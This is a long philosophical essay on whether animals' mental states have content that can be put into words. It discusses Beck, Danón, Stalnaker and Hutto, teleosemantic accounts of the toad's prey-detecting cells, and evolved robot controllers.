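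Such states also don't combine as words do. Anyone who understands "twenty is less than forty" and "twenty-one is less than forty-two" can also understand "twenty is less than twenty-one". A rat with the *w* above would almost always tell twenty from forty and twenty-one from forty-two, but with twenty against twenty-one it would be right only about 57% of the time, which is little better than guessing. According to Danón, Beck thinks animals' thoughts don't recombine freely because of this analog format, in which a magnitude inside the animal varies with the magnitude outside. If rats instead had a separate symbol for each number, noise in the system could explain the poor performance, but we would still have to explain why the noise grows with the number. We would expect that growth if the state is itself a magnitude.

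The state may still represent number. In a later paper, Sam Clarke and Beck argue that it does, rejecting some critics' argument that it is too imprecise for that and must represent an exotic substitute such as a "numerosity" or a "quantical". If Clarke and Beck are right, we know quite well what the rat's representation is about. In the terms used earlier for dogs, we can give a de re report of it but not a de dicto one.

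### Describing the Mona Lisa

Beck compares saying what an animal thinks to translating the *Mona Lisa* into words. We could describe the painting as a woman smirking slyly, but there are many ways to smirk slyly, and the painting shows only one. We could instead list the colour at each of thousands of points, and someone could reproduce the picture from that list. But the list would be about coloured points, not a woman. Beck notes that a list of which keys to press would let us reproduce a newspaper's front page, but it would not mean what the articles mean. A description of the painting can therefore be roughly right, but it cannot be an exact translation.

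Beck says that we shouldn't take the comparison literally. He claims only that animals don't think in sentences like ours, not that they think in pictures. The rat's state is not a picture of eight bursts of noise. Many formats besides sentences and pictures are possible, and we can't tell from the comparison which of them animals use.

### Could the contents be unfamiliar after all?

Danón thinks that Beck dismissed unfamiliar contents too quickly. She borrows Dennett's distinction between expressing a content and describing it. Expressing Aristotle's *eudaimonia* would require a modern phrase with the same meaning, while describing it only requires saying where it resembles our own notions and where it differs. A scholar can use the Greek word correctly and explain it in footnotes without ever finding the modern phrase, and translators have struggled with such words for much longer than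 forty years. Beck's argument therefore depends on a claim he has not shown, that people eventually manage to express unfamiliar contents.

Crelier is more optimistic, arguing from the same example that if we accept years of study and long explanations as a way to understand Aristotle's thought, we should accept them for jays too. I think this is compatible with Danón's point, because she is talking about an exact equivalent and Crelier requires only an explanation.

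Danón also answers the point about core cognition. Beck himself accepts that words fit our own core representations badly, so people and monkeys can share a content that differs from anything our words mean. In Carey's work, for example, infants treat objects as solid things that cannot pass through one another, which conflicts with the later idea that matter is made of particles.

Her main objection is that animals' thoughts may be harder to describe than a painting. "Woman" is too general to capture everything about the *Mona Lisa*, but it is correct as far as it goes. If format were our only problem with animals, we should be able to find general words that are correct about their thoughts too. Danón doubts that we can, and cites an experiment by Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth on vervet monkeys. They waited until several adult females were sitting together with their young out of sight,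 then played the scream of one of the young through a hidden loudspeaker. The mother tended to look or move towards the sound, while the other females looked at the mother. The other females evidently connected her with that infant, but "mother" implies facts about birth and species that the monkeys may not know. "Relative" is too broad because it covers other kin, and too specific because it still implies families and blood ties.

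This comparison is less decisive than it looks. "Woman" also implies things that the portrait doesn't show, such as having been born and having a skeleton. We accept the word because we don't take it to attribute all of that to the painting, and we could treat "mother" the same way. A case that the monkeys classify differently from us would be better evidence of a difference in content. Danón suggests that their category may not include a biological mother whose infant has been adopted. Researchers could play an adopted infant's scream and see which female the other monkeys look at. If they looked at the adoptive mother, "biological mother" would be the wrong label, whatever format the monkeys' thoughts have.

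Danón proposes that both explanations are right, because the two kinds of mismatch cause different mistakes. A mismatch in content makes us wrong about what an animal is thinking now, while a mismatch in format makes us wrong about what else it could think. When we say that one chimpanzee thinks another is his superior, the form of our sentence suggests that he could also think the other is *not* his superior. That may be false if his format has no way to represent negation. Similarly, a dog that sees another dog about to attack may respond to a particular combination of posture, face, sound and smell, without a separate representation of "angry" that he could apply to a cat or a person.

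The explanations can apply together, and they are not entirely independent. An animal whose format cannot represent negation cannot think that something is not yellow, so a limit on format also limits content. But contents can differ even when the format is the same. A physics professor and a new student mean different things by "time", though both think about it in sentences.

### Contents as sets of possible situations

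Beck and Danón both look for words that match an animal's content. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker instead treats the content of a belief as the set of possible situations in which the belief is true, so content doesn't resemble a sentence. Suppose a dog has watched someone hide a biscuit under the left of two cups. The content of his belief is the set of all possible situations in which the biscuit is under that cup. We can pick out this set in English without supposing that the dog has anything corresponding to "cup" or "under". A map and a sentence can have the same content in this sense, so a difference in format doesn't prevent us from stating an animal's content in words.

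*Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, applies theories of this kind to animals. It argues against what it calls the specificity argument, according to which nobody can specify a speechless animal's beliefs precisely enough to make sense of its having one belief rather than another. Sets of situations let us make sense of the difference, because two beliefs differ if there is a possible situation in which one is true and the other false. We still have to find out which set belongs to a particular belief, for example whether the dog's set includes situations in which there is a plastic biscuit under the cup. This is the disjunction problem again, and the theory alone doesn't solve it.

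However, the theory cannot distinguish two thoughts that are true in exactly the same situations. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, gives the example of the thoughts that the author of *1984* is George Orwell and that the author of *1984* is Eric Blair. Orwell was Blair, so neither thought can be true without the other, but a reader can easily believe only one of them. Stalnaker can often explain such cases in people by saying that the person doesn't know what a name refers to, but this explanation doesn't work for an animal that doesn't use names.

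Suppose one pigeon recognises triangles by their three corners and another by their three straight sides. Every triangle has both, so on Stalnaker's theory the two birds can have the same belief about a figure. Yet if an experimenter covers a corner, one bird may stop responding while the other carries on. We would have to explain this difference by how the birds process the picture, not by what they believe about it. That may be acceptable if we want to know how a bird takes the world to be, but it leaves out part of what Stich wanted from a de dicto report.

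The dissertation concludes in favor of a related theory, the situation semantics of Jon Barwise and John Perry. Stalnaker's possibilities are complete worlds, in which every question has an answer, whereas a situation can be as small as a back yard. "There is a bone in the yard" is true in the same complete worlds as "There is a bone in the yard, and either it is raining in Peru or it isn't". The yard alone makes the first sentence true but not the second, because it includes nothing about Peru. Situations therefore let us describe the dog's thought without bringing in Peru. They don't help with the pigeons, because any situation that contains a triangle's three corners also contains its three sides.

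### Beliefs that are neither true nor false

Hutto rejects Beck and Stalnaker's shared assumption that an animal's beliefs have content at all. He uses Malcolm's example of a dog that keeps barking up a tree after the cat it chased has slipped away. If the dog had chased a squirrel instead, it might wrongly think that there was a squirrel in the tree. It might also have mistaken the squirrel for a cat and wrongly think that the cat was still there, or it might think only that something chaseable was up there. Hutto sees no principled way to decide which of these the dog believes.

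Peter Carruthers, whom Hutto discusses, would reply that the difficulty comes from our limitations, not the dog's. Carruthers thinks that even a honeybee can have a thought such as "nectar is 200 metres north of the hive", built from separate concepts of nectar, distance, direction and hive. If he is right, Beck is wrong about format, and at least some animals' thoughts are built rather like sentences.

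Hutto argues that nobody has explained how a creature without language could have such contents. The best attempts appeal to natural selection. He accepts that selection can settle which things an animal's responses are aimed at, but argues that it can't settle how the animal represents them. If two descriptions fit the same things, a history of successful responses to those things fits both equally well. Hutto concludes that an animal's basic beliefs are directed at situations but don't represent them as being any particular way, so they are neither true nor false. He still calls them beliefs because we ordinarily attribute beliefs to animals based on what they do. On this view, we fail to put the dog's thought into words because it has no content to express.

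Hutto thinks people have such attitudes too. Someone may sincerely believe that people of all races deserve equal respect and yet startle differently at black and white faces. Hutto describes this as a conflict between a belief with content and an attitude without any, so he doesn't have to say that the person holds contradictory beliefs. His description would also explain why argument doesn't remove the reaction. But resistance to argument is weak evidence that a state lacks content. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we measure them, yet it is natural to say that our visual experience represents them wrongly.

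Hutto's argument from selection also depends on what we count as content. He reserves the word for how a creature represents a thing, rather than what its attitude is directed at. Stalnaker treats content as a set of possible situations, which doesn't include a way of representing them. His followers can therefore accept that selection doesn't provide one and still say that the dog's belief has content. Hutto would reply, following William James, that situations are not true or false, and that only a belief with content can be true of them. Yet he also says that every belief is directed at some possible state of affairs. If the dog's attitude is directed at the cat's being up the tree, and the cat is not there, it is hard to see what more the attitude would need to be false.

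## What does a toad's prey detector stand for?

Hutto's case against content in animals depends on what natural selection can determine. The common toad is a good test case because biologists have measured what makes it hunt, recorded from the brain cells involved and changed its behaviour by damaging the inputs to those cells. Philosophers who disagree about what the cells represent mostly accept the same facts about what the cells do. A toad can't report its thoughts, so these philosophers need some other ground for saying its states have one content rather than another.

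### Cardboard worms

In the early 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert and his co-workers began studying how toads recognise prey. A toad that notices prey first turns towards it, then follows it, fixes its gaze on it, snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth. Toads seldom turn towards a moving object that has none of the features of prey, so when a dummy circles a toad at a steady speed, the number of times per minute that the toad turns towards it measures how well the dummy passes for prey.

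Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, analysed the responses of 20 toads to black shapes moving against a white background. The starting shape was a 2.5-millimetre square, 70 millimetres from the toad's eye. In one series, the experimenters stretched the square along its direction of travel to two, four, eight and ten times its length to make "worms". In the other, they stretched it by the same amounts across its direction of travel to make "antiworms". A worm and an antiworm of the same size are identical strips, but the worm moves lengthwise and the antiworm moves sideways.

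Toads turned towards worms much more than towards antiworms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less they responded to it. Ewert and colleagues expressed the preference at each size as

*D* = (*R*ᵂ − *R*ᴬ) / (*R*ᵂ + *R*ᴬ)

where *R*ᵂ and *R*ᴬ are the average responses to the worm and the antiworm. If toads turned 30 times a minute towards a worm and 10 times towards the matching antiworm, *D* would be 0.5. It would be 1 if they ignored the antiworm altogether.

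Toads prefer a strip that moves lengthwise (a "worm") to one that moves crosswise (an "antiworm"), whichever way it crosses their field of view. A horizontal strip is therefore a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down. The preference also holds across changes in speed and distance, within limits. Toads have it just after metamorphosis, before they have caught anything, but tadpoles, which eat plants, do not.

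### Recording from the midbrain

Ewert and colleagues looked for cells that might underlie the preference by comparing the toads' behaviour with the firing of 89 cells, 30 in the retina and the rest in two regions that receive signals from it. A class of cells in the optic tectum, called T5(2), matched the behaviour best. Across the 18 cells of this class, firing varied with the length of the strip much as behaviour did, with a correlation of 0.9 for both worms and antiworms. None of the cells responded to only one shape.

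A correlation of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because each curve uses average responses at only five lengths. The experimenters also measured the firing in paralysed toads, using strips that moved more slowly than those in the behavioural tests. The match shows that the curves have similar shapes, but not that the cells make the toad turn.

Later recordings in freely moving toads are better evidence. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes a T5(2) cell whose firing rose steeply just before the toad turned towards a worm. When the same strip moved as an antiworm, the cell produced only one or two impulses and the toad stayed still. After the experimenters destroyed part of the pretectal thalamus, a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum, the cell fired strongly in response to antiworms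 too, and the toad went after them. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells makes a toad behave as if prey were in front of it.

Ewert prefers to call the cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors. In his view they pick out a category of narrow animals that move lengthwise, including beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes. He thinks their firing reflects how likely something is to belong to this category. But he uses the toads' behaviour to decide what belongs in it. This brings back the disjunction problem, because a cardboard strip that toads snap at then counts as prey.

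### Six candidates

Most philosophical discussion concerns the frog, following a famous 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", but the candidates for what the toad's detector represents are much the same. The table lists six and shows whether the firing of a T5(2) cell would be correct or mistaken under each one in four situations.

| What the firing might represent | A crawling worm | A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | A cardboard strip moving crosswise, after the brain damage | An electrode, with nothing there |
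|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct | mistaken |
| Elongated thing moving lengthwise | correct | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| Fly | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |
| Prey | correct | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |
| Toad food | correct | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |
| Elongated pattern moving lengthwise over the retina | correct | correct | mistaken | mistaken |

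The experiments already count against two of these, "small dark moving thing" and "fly". An antiworm is a small dark moving thing, yet a healthy toad largely ignores it. If the detector stood for "fly", the toad would be wrong nearly every time it caught a worm or a woodlouse. "Prey" and "toad food" fit the experiments equally well, but they differ when someone pulls a dead mealworm past on a thread, because the mealworm is food but no longer prey. The pattern on the retina and the elongated thing differ when a projector casts the right image into the toad's eye with no object in front of it.

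Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each developed a form of teleosemantics, based on biological function, that can be used to choose among the candidates. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by doing so. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can no longer perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to do so, which is how these philosophers account for mistakes. Selection need not take place over generations, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training of language models counts as selection.

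### What the firing indicates

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske holds that a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if the probability of *C*, given *R*, is one, as long as certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. It would no longer indicate this if people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started to press them. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, so once it has that function, it can misrepresent by occurring when the condition is absent.

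This seems to rule out "toad food" if we apply it strictly. Wang and Ewert mention in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* that toads may approach leaves moving in the wind and objects floating on water as if they were prey. If such things also set off the cells in ancestral toads, the firing never guaranteed that food was present, so selection could not have preserved it for indicating food. An elongated moving thing, or the pattern on the retina, is a better candidate for what the cells represent. In that case, a toad that snaps at a leaf or a cardboard strip does not misrepresent it, though a toad with a damaged pretectal thalamus does misrepresent an antiworm.

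If we accept a probability below one, the detector can make mistakes, but its firing then indicates food, prey and elongated things, each to some degree, and we need a reason to choose one of them. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents this as a dilemma for Dretske, because requiring perfect indication makes content definite but leaves too little room for mistakes.

A rule that chooses the most probable candidate doesn't help either, because it favours vague contents. "There is something on the left" is always at least as probable as "there is something at this particular spot on the left", since the first is true whenever the second is. According to Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Neander raises this problem for a suggestion Dretske made in 1988, because a toad locates its targets much more precisely than the rule would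 allow.

On Buckner's own theory, a state represents whatever the animal's learning tends to make it track better as the animal discovers that its predictions were wrong. Toads do learn to some extent. If a worm-like dummy passes repeatedly, a toad stops responding to it, but may respond fully to another dummy with different markings. This might keep it from repeatedly chasing something inedible, such as a leaf. However, the toad may simply be getting used to a repeated pattern, without having discovered that the pattern was not food. Buckner himself thinks contents close to appearances look more promising for animals with very inflexible learning, such as frogs.

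### What the toad needs

Millikan looks instead at what happens after the cells fire. She calls the system that uses a representation its consumer, here the machinery for catching prey. To find what the firing represents, we look at the past occasions when that machinery helped toads survive and reproduce, and ask what had to be true for the signal to help. Snapping helped when there was food where the toad snapped, so the firing represents toad food at that place. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, and that call represents a leopard because running into a tree is the appropriate response to a leopard.

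On Millikan's theory, a toad whose cells fire at a leaf or a cardboard strip misrepresents it as food, as most people would say. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. The cells could still represent food if they had fired at ten leaves for every beetle, as long as the beetles were worth the wasted effort.

A common objection is that Millikan's condition makes contents too specific. A worm that carries a deadly infection does the toad no good, and neither does a healthy worm with a crow standing beside it. So the firing might have to represent "uninfected food with no crow nearby". The toad also needs oxygen and gravity to benefit from its meal, but Millikan replies that content includes only conditions that normally vary with the representation, and these are always present. She could try to exclude infection in a similar way, because the cells fire the same way at healthy and infected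 worms. But they also fire the same way at nutritious and cardboard strips, so she would still need a reason to keep nutrition in the content while leaving infection out.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a different problem. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. Those with the mutation enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the rising sun or at red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu represents red. Yet these kimu would walk up to a red flag planted among snorf. They might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

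Millikan accepts this consequence. She points out that properties which matter to an animal often cannot affect its senses, and that a tortoise could never think of something as food if it could represent only what it can see. This is a fair point about a tortoise's thoughts, but it is less convincing for a cell in the visual system, because vision scientists generally hold that the brain represents visible surfaces before it represents anything hidden. Neander and Peter Schulte both object that theories like Millikan's can leave out the visible features altogether.

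### What sets the cells off

In her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander argues that a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. In her sense, a system responds only to what causally affects it. A worm's shape and movement affect a toad's eye, but its nutritional value does not, so Neander concludes that a T5(2) cell's firing represents an elongated thing moving lengthwise at a particular place. In earlier work she had favoured "small dark moving thing".

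On Neander's theory, a toad that snaps at cardboard has seen it correctly. It gets nothing to eat because some elongated moving things are inedible, not because its visual system made a mistake. The system misrepresents when an electrode sets off the cells, or when a damaged toad responds to an antiworm. Neander's theory differs clearly from Millikan's if an experimenter pushes a real worm sideways past the damaged toad and the cells fire. Neander must count this as a mistake, while Millikan can count it as correct because there is food where the toad snaps.

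Egan thinks that Neander's careful use of the experiments should end the argument among supporters of teleosemantics, but denies that it supports teleosemantics itself. Physiologists have to find the relevant cells and establish exactly what makes them fire before anyone can say what the cells were selected to respond to. By then, the explanation of how toads recognise prey is essentially complete. In Egan's view, calling the firing a representation is a convenient way to describe these findings and adds nothing of theoretical significance.

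Egan is right about the order of discovery, since Ewert didn't need to know anything about the toad's ancestors to make his measurements. But the measurements alone show only that the cells respond to a wider range of shapes after the damage, not that the original response was proper and the later one is a failure. Egan answers that the mathematical function a system computes gives us a standard of correctness. A machine that adds has made a mistake if it gives 99 as the sum of 57 and 43, whatever its history. But a damaged toad also computes some function of length and width, and computes it perfectly. Egan could reply that we choose the function that explains how toads succeed in catching prey. This is a good reply, but it relies on what the toad needs, which is also the starting point of Millikan's account.

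### Properties that selection did not separate

In 1990 Jerry Fodor raised the best-known objection to this approach. If nearly all the small dark moving things in a frog's environment are flies, a frog that snaps at small dark moving things eats exactly as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies, so selection cannot favour either. Hutto's argument from selection is a version of this. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer the objection, which has helped create the impression that teleosemantics might be doomed.

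A good reply starts from Elliott Sober's example of a child's toy. The toy contains balls of several sizes and colours, and when the child shakes it, only the smallest balls fall through the holes to the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Even when two properties always occur together, it may be that only one of them causes the result, and we can often find out which by considering what would happen if one occurred without the other. Selection also depends on causes, so it can distinguish between properties that always occur together.

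This reply excludes many of the candidates. If all the flies in a frog's pond happened to hatch on the same side, where they hatched would not help explain why the frogs did well. But the reply doesn't settle whether the toad's cells represent "toad food" or "elongated thing moving lengthwise", because the toads' success depended on both properties. Neander chooses the shape and movement, which made the cells fire, and Millikan chooses the nutrition, which made the firing useful. To decide between them, we need a reason to prefer one stage of the process, and the history of selection doesn't provide one.

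Neander's reason is that scientists who study vision want to know how the toad processes what it sees, rather than why this processing evolved. Her candidate, "elongated thing moving lengthwise", is better for that purpose because, unlike "food", it explains why the toad doesn't respond to a crosswise strip. Someone explaining why toads have such cells at all has more reason to mention food.

### How far out does the content reach?

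Another indeterminacy is whether the T5(2) cell represents the worm or the worm's image on the retina, since the cell responds to the worm only through that image. The same choice arose for Landau and Keren's dog. Philosophers call this the distality problem, from "distal", meaning distant.

Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that live in water and die in the presence of oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, this looks like a mistake. But we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

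Dretske proposed in 1986 that an animal represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it. A person can come to recognise a dog by its bark, its smell or its lead hanging in the hall, so there is no fixed list of nearer signs that the person's state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the person dies and stops learning. The proposal also seems to leave out innate perception, such as the young toad's preference for worms.

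Human concepts raise the same difficulty. In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner imagines a horse in a cow costume, with recorded mooing and the smell of manure. People would take it for a cow. Our concept of a cow therefore corresponds more closely to cow-like looks, sounds and smells than to cows, yet few of us would conclude that we never think about cows.

Neander replies that the toad's visual system responds to the image as a means of responding to the object. Selection favoured responding to the image because this let the toad respond to the worm. Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) argues that the distality problem remains even for Neander's theory, and proposes a new version of the theory based on perceptual constancy. A visual system has size constancy, for example, when its response to an object's size stays the same while the image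 of the object changes.

Ewert reports that retinal cells in freely moving toads respond according to the angle an object covers in the visual field, whereas tectal cells respond according to the object's real size. A strip 2.5 millimetres wide at a distance of 70 millimetres covers about 2 degrees, and so does a strip 5 millimetres wide at 140 millimetres. Tectal cells can thus respond differently to two objects whose images are the same size, and alike to two images of different sizes. The object's size easily explains these responses, while it is hard to see how a single pattern on the retina could.

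Earlier recordings in immobilised toads had shown tectal cells responding to the angle, as retinal cells do. An experimenter with only those recordings might reasonably have favoured the retinal pattern.

A critic can still describe the cell as responding to a long list of combinations of image size and distance cue. The reply is that these combinations have only the object's size in common, so that size explains why the cell responds to them and not to others. This seems the best available answer to the distality problem, though not a complete one. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent theories based on information alone still assign contents at the wrong distance.

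The toad's constancy also has limits. It snaps at the front end of a black strip moving on a white background, where a real animal's head would be. If the strip is white and the background black, it snaps at the back end and usually misses. Ewert explains that in both cases the toad aims at the end where the scene gets darker as the strip moves. The toad responds to the object's own size but uses a change in the light to choose where to snap. Schulte's approach may therefore give an external content for the size the toad sees but leave the content that guides its aim in doubt.

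### Could there be no further fact?

Daniel Dennett thinks that many of these disputes have no answer. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) he imagines a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin of the same size and weight, and people eventually choose such machines for that reason. Accepting the local coin is at first an error and later the machine's function. Dennett argues that the meaning of the state the machine enters when it accepts a coin depends on how people use the machine, and that no internal or deeper fact about the machine settles what the state really means. He says the same of organisms, with natural selection taking the place of people.

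Dennett applies this to frogs in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He imagines zookeepers who rescue some frogs from a fly-catching species and feed them by launching pellets past them. The frogs thrive, and after some generations none of them has ever seen a fly. Dennett asks what the signals from their eyes to their brains now represent. If the answer has changed from "fly" to "pellet", there was no exact moment when it changed.

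Millikan and Neander can reply that the state's content never changed in the story. If the state represents frog food, it was correct about the first pellet, because pellets nourish frogs. If it represents small dark moving things, its content also stayed the same. The story causes trouble only for "fly", which was a poor candidate anyway. Even where a content does change gradually, with no exact moment of change, it can still be definite before and after, just as some people are definitely children even though people become adults gradually.

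Dennett's more general claim is harder to answer. Millikan and Neander could agree on every measurement of a toad and on its evolutionary history, and still disagree about whether snapping at cardboard is a mistake. If nothing else could show that one of them is right, it is reasonable to suspect that they are describing the same facts for different purposes. Neander can reply that explaining vision is a particular purpose with its own standards, and that her answer is correct by those standards. But then the firing has a definite content only relative to a kind of explanation. We could still put the toad's state into words by saying what it represents for each kind. Dennett holds that our own thoughts are no different in principle, which Fodor and many others have found much harder to accept than the claim about frogs.

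### Does any of this require a human category?

None of the three theories requires the content to match a human concept. Depending on the theory, a cell's firing represents what it has the function of indicating, what made it useful to the toad, or what it has the function of responding to, and people may or may not have a word for that. "Toad food" is an English phrase, but we understand it by finding out what nourishes toads. Millikan also intends her theory to involve a match in structure between representations and what they represent, which doesn't require a human category either.

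Ewert's results suggest what a content without a matching word might look like. We could plot a moving strip's length along its path against its width across the path, and shade the region in which toads respond. The shaded region would describe the category better than "worm" or "prey" does. Its boundary depends on the ratio of the two measurements, and shifts with the season and the toad's experience. During the mating season toads are much less ready to hunt. Toads regularly fed mealworms by hand come to treat large moving objects, such as the hand, as prey, and lose this habit if a particular part of the forebrain stops working. A full description would need different graphs for different conditions, but people could draw all of them.

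Human categories enter through the design of the experiments, as they did with Herrnstein's photographs of trees. Ewert and colleagues chose to vary the length and width of rectangles, and they acknowledge that T5(2) cells may have further properties that nobody has measured. The theories allow for unfamiliar contents but don't provide a way to choose the dummies that would reveal them.

### Receptors that follow the needs of the skin

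The graph at least describes things outside the toad. In "Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States" (1996), Kathleen Akins argues that we should not assume the senses work by detecting external properties at all. Her main example is the sense of temperature in human skin. If it worked like a thermometer, its receptors' activity would correspond consistently to the temperature of the skin or of whatever touches it.

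Some temperature receptors in the skin respond to warmth and others to cold, and their proportions vary across the body, so the same object can feel different on the face and on the hand. A cold receptor's steady firing rate peaks at a moderately cool temperature and falls on either side, so two temperatures can produce the same rate. A sudden change in temperature produces a burst of firing that depends on both the starting temperature and the new one. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

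Akins argues that the skin's temperature receptors respond in ways that suit the body's needs, and so are not badly made thermometers. Different areas of skin can tolerate different amounts of heat, and a rapid change may be dangerous even before the temperature itself is. She calls such a system "narcissistic" because it registers how things affect the body rather than how things are. She concludes that theories of content that start from the detection of external properties have taken for granted something they needed to explain. A creature could behave very well with such senses, and we would still have to explain how it came to represent objects and their properties.

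The toad's cells partly fit this description. A worm produces only weak firing when the toad is inattentive, so how strongly a cell fires depends on the toad's condition as well as on the strip. However, Ewert found that a cell in an inattentive toad still responded more to worms than to antiworms, and this difference depends on something outside the animal.

The strongest reply to Akins is that a state can correctly or incorrectly represent even a property that involves the body. "Warming fast enough to harm this patch of skin" describes a relation between an object and a person. No single word expresses it, but it is as real as the object's temperature. Millikan's theory leads naturally to such contents because it starts from what the body has to do. Such contents also allow for error. Menthol makes cold receptors fire when nothing has cooled the skin, so the firing is incorrect if it represents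 a loss of heat that matters to the body.

This reply works only if we can specify the relation without referring to the receptors. If "harmful" meant whatever produces a certain rate of firing, the receptors could never be wrong, and we would have the disjunction problem again. For skin, physiologists can avoid this by measuring how much heating damages the tissue in different places, and how quickly, and comparing the results with the firing. If the two agree well, they can state what the receptors represent as a formula involving temperature, rate of change and place on the body, even though no ordinary word such as "hot" or "cold" matches it.

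## Do evolved neural controllers contain states that stand for anything?

Researchers can record, freeze or alter any signal in an evolved neural controller, because the signals are numbers in a computer. They can also look up every trial on which selection acted. Biologists studying a toad can record from only a few of its cells at a time, and they know little about the particular meals that shaped its ancestors. The designer of a controller also specifies only the task, such as moving to the centre of a room, so any state that stands for something wasn't simply programmed in.

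Cliff and Noble, in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, describe a version of simulated evolution that works on "genomes", strings of characters that each encode one network and sometimes the layout of its sensors. A network's fitness is its score for steering the robot, and genomes with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. The program makes each offspring by combining parts of two parents' genomes and changing a few characters at random. The offspring replace the whole old population, and the cycle repeats for a set number of generations or until fitness stops rising.

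Fitness depends only on what the robot does, so a network that finds the centre of a room with an internal map scores no better than one that does so equally well without a map. Researchers therefore have to examine a successful network to find out whether it represents anything.

### A robot with two pixels

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved a simulated robot with two light sensors, which gave it an image of two pixels. It had to find the centre of a circular room with a black wall and a white floor and ceiling. Selection determined the network's connections, where the sensors sat, and how wide an angle each took in. The robot learned nothing during its lifetime, but after enough generations it could find the centre and stay there.

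An engineer given the same job might design a controller that stores the readings the sensors give at the centre, compares the current readings with them and steers to reduce the difference. Cliff and Noble report that analyses of the evolved network found no stored readings or comparison of this kind.

The analyses used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. The network's state is the activity of all its units at a given moment. An attractor is a state that the network moves towards from nearby states, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In this robot, light on the sensors pushes the network towards one state or another, the network's state drives the wheels, and the robot's movement changes the light that reaches the sensors. Some attractors correspond to situations such as being at the centre of the room, and researchers can use them to explain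 and predict the robot's path.

Cliff and Noble regard an attractor that corresponds to being at the centre as no more than a correlation, although it is an obvious candidate for a state that stands for the centre. They support their view with a thought experiment adapted from Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles*. Two robots stand in a dark room with a light bulb on the floor. Each has a light sensor at the front left and front right, a motor for each rear wheel, and a closed box between the sensors and the motors. When the bulb comes on, robot A turns towards it and speeds up until it hits the bulb. Robot B turns away, quickly at first and then more slowly, and rolls to a halt.

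Each box contains only two wires with an amplifier on each. In robot A, the left sensor drives the right motor and the right sensor drives the left motor. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, which turns the robot left, towards the bulb. In robot B, each sensor drives the motor on its own side, so light on the left turns the robot right. Nothing in either box compares the signals or stores the position of the bulb. Circuits that measure the two signals, compare them with reference values and send commands to the motors would also work, and an engineer who had to guess what was in the boxes would probably suggest them.

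The example of Braitenberg's robots shows how easily people overestimate the machinery behind a piece of behaviour. Unlike the two-pixel robot's network, the wires in these robots have no internal states that persist after the light has changed, so they can't show whether such states represent anything.

### Who uses the representation?

Part of the case against representation is Harvey's (1992) argument, in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, that the verb "represent" always relates four things: "P is used by Q to represent R to S". Writers of English use the letters "mast" to represent part of a ship to readers of English. Cliff and Noble point out that writers of Serbo-Croat use the same letters to represent ointment or lard to their own readers. We therefore can't say what the letters represent without saying who writes and reads them.

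Scientists can use a pattern of activity in a robot to represent a light bulb to one another. To say that the robot itself uses the pattern this way, they have to find things inside it that play the parts of Q and S. Harvey allows that they can do this by dividing the network into parts that communicate, such as layers. But there are usually many ways to divide a network and little reason to prefer one, and who represents what to whom depends on where the observer draws the boundaries. Cliff and Noble add that a part which "reads" the representation seems to be a smaller agent inside the robot, whose understanding we would also have to explain.

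They also require that a representation be able to misrepresent, and claim that nothing in these simple machines can. They quote Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein on a robot with a wire that carries a positive voltage whenever something red is in view. An observer may say that the voltage represents red, but Brooks and Stein write that for the robot the voltage "*is* the presence of something red".

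Cliff and Noble conclude that talk of knowledge and representation is useful until researchers discover how a system works, but has no useful place in the finished explanation. They warn that explaining an evolved animal or machine by its supposed internal models may produce a theory that is "internally consistent, computationally plausible, and entirely wrong".

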